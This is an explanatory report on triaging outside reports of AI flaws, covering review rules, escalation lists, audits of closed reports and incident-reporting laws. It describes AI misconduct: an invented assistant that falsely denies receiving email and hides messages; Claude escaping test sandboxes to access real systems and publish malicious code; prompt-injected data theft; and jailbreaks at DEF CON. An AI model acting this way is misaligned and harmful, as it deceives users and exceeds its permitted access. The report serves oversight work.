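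Most of the evidence for a separate route for unclassified reports comes from cases where there wasn't one. The lapsed monitoring at the car safety regulator is one example, although a staff member responsible for such reports might also have missed the ignition switch defect.

### Two readers, and what happens when they disagree

A second reader is an obvious way to catch reports that the first one misjudges, but whether it helps depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose each reader passes 70% of valid reports and 20% of empty ones, meaning reports with no real flaw behind them. If one reader passes a report with probability p and the two judge independently, the probabilities for the pair are:

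Both pass it: p²

At least one passes it: 1 − (1 − p)²

A single reader passes 70% of valid reports and 20% of empty ones. If two readers must agree, 49% of valid reports and 4% of empty ones pass. If either reader is enough, 91% of valid reports and 36% of empty ones pass. The table applies these rates to 1,000 reports, of which 100 are valid.

| Rule | Valid reports passed | Empty reports passed | Valid reports closed | Readings needed |
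|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70 | 180 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 49 | 36 | 51 | 1,250 |
| Either is enough | 91 | 324 | 9 | 1,750 |

If both people must agree to pass a report, the second person reads only the 250 reports that the first one passed. If either person can pass a report alone, the second person reads the 750 that the first one rejected.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out this result in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* for organisations that choose projects. They compared centralised economies with markets, where an inventor turned away by one firm can try another. They point out that the two rules give different outcomes only when reviewers disagree. In the example, the readers disagree about 330 reports, of which 42 are valid and 288 are empty. Accepting those reports therefore leads to about seven wasted checks for each extra flaw found. That is worthwhile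 if missing a flaw harms the company more than seven wasted checks would.

Finding each extra flaw takes more wasted checks as valid reports become rarer. If only ten of the 1,000 reports were valid, it would take about 75. A company that receives mostly invalid reports, and where a missed flaw would do little harm, should therefore require both readers to agree before it checks a report. But if a missed flaw could injure someone, even 75 wasted checks may be justified.

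Many companies may have adopted the stricter rule without meaning to. If a bounty platform can close a report and the customer can also close any report the platform passes, both have to accept a report for it to stay open. The platform's filter saves the customer's staff a lot of reading, but the customer's check can close more valid reports and cannot reopen one the platform has already closed.

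The benefit of a second reader also depends on the two readers making different mistakes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explicitly assumes that one member's chance of error is independent of another's. Two triagers who learned from the same handbook and examples will tend to miss the same reports. Suppose that 15 of the 100 valid reports describe something neither reader has learned to recognise, and that each still catches 70 overall. A report that needs only one acceptance then has an 82% chance of passing, down from 91% with fully independent errors. If both readers missed the same 30 reports, the second reader would add nothing.

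Readers are most likely to share a blind spot when a failure is of a new kind. Sah conjectures that people reject unfamiliar ideas very often, even very good ones, and that requiring several approvals therefore particularly harms innovation. When photocopying became feasible, for instance, almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see an attractive market for it. This is a selected example, since people tend to forget the unfamiliar ideas that deserved rejection. But if two readers judge independently and each passes only 30% of valid reports of an unfamiliar kind, 9% of those reports pass when both readers must agree and 51% when either is enough.

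A company can make two readers less likely to make the same mistakes by pairing people from different teams and hiding the first reader's verdict from the second. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions would be a poor pair. A person and a model would probably be better, although a model trained on that person's past decisions could repeat their mistakes.

Readers may also become stricter when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz show that decision makers whose acceptance is final should be stricter than those who know someone else will check it. If each reader passed 60% of valid reports instead of 70%, the lenient rule would pass 84% of them. That is still better than one reader at 70%, but the company should measure the gain after the change rather than assume the full 21 points.

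*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also weighs the benefit of further evaluation against its cost. Two full readings of every report may be too expensive for a company with a long queue. It could reserve the second reading for reports about model behaviour and those the first reader found hard to categorise, where one person's judgement is least reliable.

For decades, at least two analysts have read each report sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use the system to report dangerous situations confidentially, including many where nobody was hurt. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Before they classify an event, they look for hazards that need immediate attention and alert the aviation authorities if they find any.

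This order of work helps with a failure that fits no category, because an analyst can recognise that two aircraft nearly collided without knowing which code applies. At the car safety regulator, by contrast, a complaint's category helped determine which screener saw it. However, NASA's system has advantages that an AI company lacks. Its analysts have long careers in the work they read about, and they have no product to defend because NASA is neither the airline nor the regulator. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British government will look at how companies and others could identify and report near misses involving AI, but it has not settled the details.

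### What reviewers can compare a new failure with

A reviewer who has no category for a report can ask whether the system did what its maker said it would. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers invited hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

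A panel of staff responsible for OLMo's safety judged each report on whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour was inconsistent with the model's documentation. The panel wrote new documentation for the event, because nobody can show that a model departs from its intended behaviour until that behaviour has been stated. The panel claimed in the documentation that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, which gave participants a lot to test.

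One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The report involved no attack or offensive text, so a security bounty would probably have rejected it. OLMo's documentation could be read to mean that the model was suitable for legal questions, and the panel changed it to rule out that use.

That correction was useful, but it also shows the main weakness of judging models against documentation. The panel changed the promise but not the model's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes harm much less likely among responsible users. They did not test this, and many people who ask a chatbot about a tenancy dispute will never read its documentation. A company could also remove flaws from its records by promising less. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw avoids part of this problem because it includes violations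 of implicit policies. For example, a report that a chatbot encouraged delusions would count even if the company had never written that it should not.

### Joint review by safety and security staff

The DEF CON panel needed its specialists in language models, AI safety, computer security and law. For some reports it had to judge whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and for others what counts as harmful in different cultures. McGregor and colleagues think the panel could judge everything it received partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. They expect reports from the general public to vary more.

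The panel also found a flaw in how the model and the software around it worked together. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a second model that checks for harmful requests and answers. The panel expected WildGuard to replace a harmful exchange with a guaranteed refusal, but the organisers' software only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Many of the reports reflected this setting, directly or indirectly. A reviewer who considered only the model might have taken each one for another jailbreak.

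An AI company could hold a weekly review of reports that fit no category, with at least one person from security and one from safety. Rehberger's report of data theft from Claude would suit such a review, because a safety specialist could have explained why the model obeyed the hidden text and a security engineer could have asked why the sandbox let the data out. Rerouting reports between teams, as OpenAI may do, still gives each report to only one team at a time.

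The rule for disagreements matters as much here as it does for two readers. Suppose security, safety and product staff each independently recognise 70% of valid reports. If any one of them can veto a report, 34% of valid reports survive, compared with 97% if any one of them can accept it. Sah makes the same point about companies in which technical, marketing and financial staff can each reject a new idea. A joint review should therefore let any one member keep a report open, even if the others would close it.

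A meeting where four people spend 15 minutes on a report takes an hour of skilled work, and waiting for one delays urgent cases. Review meetings should be reserved for reports that the two readers disagree about and those on the unclassified route. A report of active data theft should go straight to the people who can stop it.

### A short list of signs that always require escalation

Drug regulators set a useful precedent by reviewing some serious reports without waiting for a pattern. The European Medicines Agency uses statistics to find suspected side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular medicine. It also keeps a list of designated medical events, such as acute liver failure and aplastic anaemia (in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells). Staff review reports of these events however few there are. The events are serious and medicines often cause them,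 so even one report may be informative.

A similar list for AI intake should describe outcomes, since the cause of a new failure is usually unknown. An invented first version might be:

- Someone has died or been seriously injured, or may be soon.
- One person's private information has reached another.
- The system took an action that its user had not asked for and could not easily undo.
- The system gave its user a false account of what it had done.
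- Two people with no apparent connection describe the same odd behaviour.

A triager who saw any of these signs would have to pass the report to someone with more time or authority instead of closing it. This would make escalation safer for the triager, who could point to the list if the report turned out to be invalid. The last sign is the hardest to apply because a person or some software has to keep track of earlier reports.

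The list has to stay short. The European list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because many patients would develop them without the medicine. Similarly, "the user was upset" would be a poor sign for a chatbot with millions of users, because many of them are upset before they open it. A long list would also make staff chase pointless tips, which FBI agents complained about after Parkland.

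Like any list, this one reflects what its makers have imagined. It also guarantees only that someone will look at the report, and that may not be enough. The panel that declined to investigate the Cobalt's air bags had been told of four deaths. For the most serious signs, the rule should require a test or a call to the reporter before anyone can close the case.

### Closures that say what would change them

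When staff close a report, they should give the reason and say what evidence would change their decision. Instead of "Not reproducible," they could write, "We tried your prompt ten times in new conversations and did not see this. We would look again if you could send the whole conversation." A reporter who knows that the failure only appears after three weeks of conversation can then see that staff tested the wrong thing.

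The DEF CON trial gives some evidence that such feedback improves reports. A security engineer first submitted single prompts that made OLMo produce harmful text. The panel explained that one bad answer might be chance and asked for evidence of a systematic failure. After several discussions, the engineer provided that evidence and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues describe the engineer as representative of the hackers there, but we can't tell from one case how many others gave up.

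According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, using opaque rubrics. A reporter who does not know the standard cannot meet it or sensibly dispute the result.

Writing reasons for closing reports takes time. In the two-reader example with the lenient rule, staff close 585 of the 1,000 reports after the first readings. Spending five minutes on a written reason for each would take about 49 hours. The DEF CON panel saved time by using standard replies for most early rejections and writing individual ones for reports that had survived deeper review. An AI company could do the same if its standard replies are specific enough to correct a mistake.

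Explaining why a report was closed also helps people who want to get around the triager's objections. Someone who mass-produces reports with a language model can paste in the explanation and ask for a version that satisfies it. Triagers should therefore ask for evidence that is hard to invent, such as a conversation the company can find in its own logs. If triagers have to explain only closures, they may also start passing weak reports to avoid writing explanations, much as hurried patent examiners grant weak patents. This would matter less if reviewing those reports at the next stage took little effort.

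### Spending effort in stages

One objection to a wide intake is that it makes an overloaded queue worse. Staff could not accept reports of every kind of flaw if they had to investigate each one fully.

Staff can sort reports in stages, giving each one a brief look and spending more time only on those that still look promising. The DEF CON panel used its full review only for reports that had passed quicker checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they demonstrated a known kind of failure once without showing that it was systematic.

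In the example of 1,000 reports, suppose reading a report takes five minutes, a short test takes half an hour and a full investigation takes an eight-hour day. Suppose also that the short test keeps 90% of the valid reports it receives and 10% of the empty ones.

| Stage | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 1,750 | 146 |
| Short tests | 415 | 208 |
| Full investigations | 114 | 914 |

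With two readers, the stages take 1,268 hours in total, compared with 8,000 for investigating everything, and find 82 of the 100 flaws. With only one reader, they would take 856 hours and find 63. The second reader therefore adds about 22 hours of work for each additional flaw found, including the day spent investigating it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the flaw, but the company can use this figure to help decide.

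The short test is the weak point because it will usually miss a rare failure. Staff should not close a report only because a short test found nothing. If the reported failure would be serious if real, and the test may have missed the conditions that trigger it, staff should send the report to the unclassified route.

The first stage carries a similar danger. The DEF CON panel rejected most reports there as insignificant, but the significance of a failure is hard to judge when its consequences are unknown. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many of these reports described real flaws, so the trial shows that a small panel can work through 200 reports in stages, but not how many good ones it lost. It probably helped that the panel sent reports back for improvement and that the participants were in the same room, whereas a parent who gets a standard email may give up.

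Rewards can also undermine the stages. To keep participants motivated, the panel introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants soon sent large numbers of jailbreaks to collect the $50, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying it for jailbreaks. The small payments did keep the security engineer going long enough to find bigger flaws. A company that wants to thank people for early observations might do better to offer credit or limit the number of small payments per person.

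### One ambiguous report, step by step

In an invented example, a school administrator uses an AI assistant that sorts her email and summarizes it each morning. She notices that the summaries have left out one colleague, Daniel, for three weeks. His messages are unread in her archive. When she asked the assistant last Tuesday whether Daniel had written, it said no.

The assistant could be working as designed, since it is supposed to archive unimportant mail. The summary could also contain a mistake, or the model could be misreporting its own actions. There is no sign of an attacker, and no information has left her account. Under a typical security scope, a triager could reasonably close the report as intended behaviour.

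On the redesigned form, she answers that harm has occurred, because she missed a deadline Daniel had written to her about. She answers no to the bad intent question because she cannot think how anyone would misuse this. She does not know the model's version, so she chooses "unknown". In the free-text box, she mentions what the assistant told her on Tuesday.

The first reader, who works in security, would close the report because the product is meant to archive mail. The second reader, from the safety team, has not seen that verdict and passes the report on. The archiving feature does not explain why the assistant denied that Daniel had written, and the escalation list includes false accounts of the system's own actions.

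A triager then spends half an hour testing the assistant by sending a new account 20 messages from an invented colleague. The assistant summarises all 20. This is only weak evidence against the reported failure, because the new account has none of the administrator's history. The triager sends the report to the unclassified route with the note "May depend on what the assistant remembers about this user."

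The owner emails the administrator for permission to read the assistant's saved notes about her, and she agrees. One note records that she finds messages from Daniel stressful, which she had mentioned in passing a month earlier. The assistant had apparently treated the remark as an instruction to keep his messages away from her.

At the joint review, the safety specialist asks whether the assistant does this to other people, and the product manager suggests showing users what it has archived and why. The security engineer who would have closed the report then asks where else the notes can come from. The assistant also saves notes from incoming email, so a stranger could send a message saying that the administrator does not want to hear from her bank, and the assistant might hide the bank's fraud warnings. The owner changes her answer about bad intent to yes, and the report is now classed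 as a vulnerability as well as an incident.

So far the company has spent about four hours on it. The outcome depended on several people, including the administrator, doing slightly more than they had to. If she had refused to share the notes, the owner would probably have closed the report with a reply like "We sent 20 messages to a new account and the assistant showed them all. We think the cause may be in its saved notes about you, which we have not seen. We will reopen this if you share them, or if another user reports missing messages."

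## How can wrongly closed reports be found and reopened?

Telling reporters what evidence would change the decision to close their report only helps if they write back. Many won't, so a company has to check its closed reports itself to find out how many were valid.

The figures that companies usually track are little help in finding wrongly closed reports. Time to close improves when triagers close reports without testing them. Complaints come only from reporters who learn of a closure and think it worth disputing. The share of valid reports among those that pass the first screen can rise even when the screen closes more valid reports. In the earlier invented example, the screen passed 270 of 300 valid reports in an ordinary month and 140 of 700 invalid ones, so 66% of the reports it passed were valid. A stricter screen that passed 150 of the valid reports and 35 of the invalid ones would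 raise this share to 81%, but it would close 150 valid reports instead of 30.

### Reading a random sample of closed reports

The simplest way to find wrongly closed reports is to properly investigate a random sample of closed ones. The invented example of a flood of mostly junk reports left 7,650 closed. Suppose staff investigate 300 of these and find that three are valid. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 77 valid reports among the 7,650. But chance could easily have made the count one or six instead of three, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 16 to 221 valid reports.

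A sample with no valid reports would not prove that the pile had none. If a share p of the closed reports is valid, the probability of finding none in a sample of 300 is approximately:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If about 1% of the closed reports were wrongly closed, or about 76 reports, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. So finding none in the sample doesn't rule out about 76 wrongful closures. In the invented flood, 50 reports were wrongly closed, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in seven.

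A 1% error rate among closed reports can mean a large loss of valid ones, because most closed reports are junk. The manager should also compare the estimated number of wrongly closed reports with the 450 valid reports that passed the screen. If the screen closed another 77 valid reports, it lost about 15% of all valid reports. Because the estimate of 77 is uncertain, the true loss could be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

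Narrowing that range takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing 300 reports at an hour each would occupy two engineers for about a month. A sample four times as large, with 12 valid reports in it, would still leave a range of roughly 40 to 130.

Staff could improve the estimate with less work by sampling more heavily where mistakes seem most likely. Suppose 650 of the 7,650 closed reports are about model behaviour. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 25 of them, and if none of those were valid, the true rate of valid reports in that group could still be as high as 11%. If staff instead took 150 reports from this group and 150 from the rest, finding no valid reports among the first 150 would lower that limit to about 2%. They would then have to weight the two results by group size to estimate the total.

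This arithmetic is correct only if reviewers recognise valid reports. Reviewers who learned the same categories as the triager will often repeat the triager's mistake. If the sample contained three valid reports of familiar kinds and three of an unfamiliar kind, they would find only the first three. Their estimate of the error rate would be half what it should be, and the 95% range would not account for the reports they missed.

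The sample therefore needs different readers, such as people from another team or outside the company. They should not see the original label, and they should be able to test the product as well as read the file.

Having two groups read the sample separately also gives a rough estimate of how many valid reports both missed. Suppose the first group finds six valid reports and the second finds five, and three of these were found by both. The second group found half of the first group's six, so it probably found about half of all the valid reports, which puts the total at about ten. Together the groups found eight, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is very rough with counts this small, and it will be too low if both groups tend to miss the same kinds of report.

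### Planting reports with known answers

A company can avoid arguments about which closed reports were valid by planting reports it already knows are valid. Airports do something similar, called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the security officer notices it, and immediately shows the officer the result.

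Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added a picture to about 3% of bags. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took roughly 100 tests per officer. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication, but the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 tests per officer, depending on the period. The number generally rose as average scores improved, because officers who all score near the maximum are hard to tell apart.

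The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray position. Officers who did well on the projected pictures also did better in these tests. But officers detected only 79% of the real items on average, which was lower than their scores on the pictures. Picture scores therefore probably overstate how well officers detect real weapons. One likely reason is that some of the pictures look artificial, a problem that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied with security officers in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Officers may also have recognised pictures they had seen before.

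Few companies could give every triager 100 planted reports in six months, but they could measure the team as a whole. If ten triagers received ten planted reports each and handled 80 of the 100 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the team's true rate would be about 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but the test would not show which triager was best. Planted reports might also improve triage. People tend to miss rare targets, and airports add pictures of threats to X-ray scans partly to make threats less rare for screeners. Whether this works for written reports is unknown, and nobody appears to have published results from planted reports at an AI company.

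A good planted report is hard to make because it has to describe a real flaw that isn't in the company's records yet. Otherwise, a triager would be right to close it as invalid or as a duplicate. One solution is for the company's own testers to send some of their discoveries through the public form before logging them internally. This would delay a fix by a few days, so it would be a bad idea for urgent flaws.

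Planted reports sent through the public form would also test the platform's analysts and any cap on submissions, such as the one that blocked Bynario, while those placed directly in a triager's queue would test only the triager. Either way, they can only cover failures that someone inside the company has already recognised.

### Searching old records for a new failure

Once staff understand a new kind of failure, they can search for earlier cases in records that had seemed unimportant. Anthropic did this in July 2026, although it searched transcripts of its own tests rather than outside reports.

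On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. They had identified all three, the earliest from April, by the day after the search began.

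The tests were supposed to be simulations with no internet access, and Claude was told this, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, knew about the mistake until the search. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

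Some of the evidence had always been easy to read. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The three incidents involved only six runs, about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. Random review is therefore the right way to estimate how often staff make mistakes, but a targeted search is far better at finding a rare failure that someone can describe. Even a large search may miss incidents. By September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covered four such incidents.

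A company could search its closed reports in the same way whenever it confirms a new kind of failure or another company announces one. It should search for what people experienced rather than rely on the reports' labels, because the staff who chose those labels had not recognised the failure. At the car safety regulator, a search for "knee" and "key" would have found complaints filed under headlights and steering. A language model could also search for reports that describe the same behaviour in different words, but staff would still have to test what it found.

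Searching closed reports would also help companies answer questions such as the one from Rep. Casar's office about earlier warnings. But companies can only do this if they have kept the reports, along with the conversations and model versions. Keeping them may conflict with users' reasonable wish to have their data deleted. The reporting form could ask people whether the company may keep their evidence for, say, two years.

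### Appeals, publication and outside bodies

All these methods depend on a company that wants to find its mistakes. If it doesn't, someone outside has to press the case.

The first step is usually an appeal. HackerOne, for example, offers mediation to researchers who disagree with a company's decision. An appeal is most useful when someone who did not make the original decision reviews it, and when the reporter knows why the report was closed and can respond to that reason. Platforms like HackerOne are not fully independent, because the companies are their customers.

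Appeals also reward persistence, as the Node.js maintainer's experience suggests. Requiring reporters to provide new evidence or identify a specific mistake in the company's stated reason would discourage people who just repeat themselves. The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of how often companies wrongly close reports, because reporters choose which closures to contest.

Publication can work quickly. Anthropic reversed its closure of Rehberger's report five days after receiving it, and Lovable restricted access to users' chats once the story was public. But publishing an unfixed flaw alerts attackers, and a reporter who publishes without permission may lose a bounty. Publication also works best for people with an audience, and a user whose evidence is an intimate conversation with a chatbot may not want to publish it.

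A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can contact companies on the reporter's behalf, which is particularly useful when the maker of a model and the maker of a product each say that the flaw belongs to the other. The center can't force anyone to fix a flaw, but its policy is normally to disclose the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It also handles some reports beyond conventional software flaws, and in April 2025 it published a note about jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. A complaint about bad advice, with no attacker involved, would probably fall outside its work.

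Incident databases have even less power over companies, but companies could use them to check their own decisions. For each public incident involving its product, a company could look for earlier reports of the same problem and see how staff handled them. This would find reports that staff closed before the problem caused a known harm. It would miss flaws that have not yet hurt anyone and harm that never reached the news.

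### Staff who disagree with a closure

Engineers and triagers may also think that a colleague wrongly closed a report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives some employees of large frontier developers a formal way to raise serious concerns. These companies train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share these disclosures with officers and directors at least every quarter, except for anyone the employee accuses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same requirement.

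This channel would rarely help with an ordinary wrongly closed report. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. The concern must also involve a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this high threshold and notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. An analyst at a bounty platform would probably not qualify either.

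A triager worried about a closed report of leaked emails would therefore need an ordinary internal channel with a much lower threshold. The monthly update would still be a good rule to copy, because it makes it harder for the company to forget a case.

### What companies must report to governments

Reporting laws mostly govern what companies tell governments and contain little about how companies treat people who report flaws to them. The reporting rules in New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois act takes effect the same day, according to WSGR Data Advisor. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine.

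| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Illinois act | The company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | The company establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or probably did | Immediately, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

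None of these reporting rules requires a company to answer a member of the public who has reported a flaw. The three state laws require developers to publish a way to contact them, but not to investigate the messages they receive or explain why they closed a report. A company could therefore report every incident on time and still ignore the messages sent through its feedback form.

The state laws also cover very few events. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California and Illinois. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises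 catastrophic risk. Rehberger's data theft report fits none of these. The break-ins that Anthropic found and disclosed probably don't either, because the company reported no injuries and saw no deliberate attempt to escape, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. According to DLA Piper (2025), it includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

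According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

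Another EU law covers security flaws in digital products more generally. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most bounty reports describe flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so closing one would not normally break this rule.

### Do these thresholds encourage companies to play incidents down?

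A company that must report serious incidents has a reason to decide that an event was not serious, and vague definitions make this easier. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many terms undefined or loosely defined, and that companies have complained about the confusion. A lawyer could argue in good faith either way about whether a harm was "serious" or whether a chatbot "indirectly" led to it.

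The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large frontier developer. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine for hiding a first incident would be at most $100,000, and a report that led to an investigation could easily cost more. But the reputational damage from a proven cover-up could be much larger than the fine, and this probably matters more to a company that sells to banks and governments.

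The laws also differ in when the reporting period starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so staff cannot delay it by leaving a report marked unconfirmed. In California, it starts on "discovering" an incident, which leaves more room for argument. Under Article 73, it depends partly on the company finding a causal link, although for a death, suspicion is enough.

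Even under the stricter wording, a company that never tests a report may never learn the facts that would trigger the deadline. These laws therefore do more to discourage staff from mislabelling what they know than to discourage them from closing a report before they know much.

There is no good evidence yet of how companies respond to this incentive. OpenAI's report to the AI Office and Anthropic's publication of its own incidents are encouraging, but companies choose what to reveal, and outsiders can't count what they leave out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how many incidents happened. It also describes an open letter arguing that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations.

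Companies could make these decisions easier to check by recording why they judged an event not reportable. Wallace and Burnett recommend such records in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*. Their firm sells incident-management software and so stands to gain from the advice, but the advice is sound. An inspector could check a random sample of the records to see whether a different reader would have reached the same decision.

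The Illinois audit does not go this far. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's section on safety frameworks, which are their published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section. Auditors may still look at how a company identifies incidents, because its framework must describe this and the company must follow its framework. But the act does not require them to examine closed reports. Oddly, a federal law can replace the act's requirements only if that law includes an audit of incident reporting.

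### Government offices can close reports too

A person who gets no answer from a company can report a critical safety incident to the state. In all three states, officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. This sensibly protects a small office from being overwhelmed by junk reports, but it also lets officials ignore the people most likely to know about incidents that a company has missed or played down.

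The form is another obstacle because anyone filling it in must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Ordinary people therefore have to apply a legal definition that many lawyers would find difficult. A parent reporting a harmful chatbot conversation could easily fail at this step.

The history of the GM ignition switch is strong evidence that public officials can dismiss valid reports when they have a long queue and rigid categories. State AI offices do have one advantage over a company's triagers in that they did not build the product. The Illinois agency will charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, but developers cannot choose or dismiss the agency. It should therefore face much less pressure to please them than the Gujarat auditors faced from the polluting plants that chose and paid them.

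Article 73 of the EU AI Act will make it harder for national authorities to close a case without anyone else knowing. They must take appropriate measures within seven days of a company's notification, and they must immediately tell the European Commission about every serious incident, even if they have taken no action. These rules apply to reports from companies, so they would not help a member of the public whose complaint never became a company report.

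Outsiders will find it hard to check how well the state offices do this work. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests in California, and the New York and Illinois laws have similar exemptions. Some secrecy is justified, since a report could describe an attack that still works. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. But the laws only require these to cover incidents that officials have reviewed, so a report from the public that nobody opened need not be counted. An office could fix this by publishing how many reports it received from the public, how many its staff read, and what they found in a random sample of the rest.
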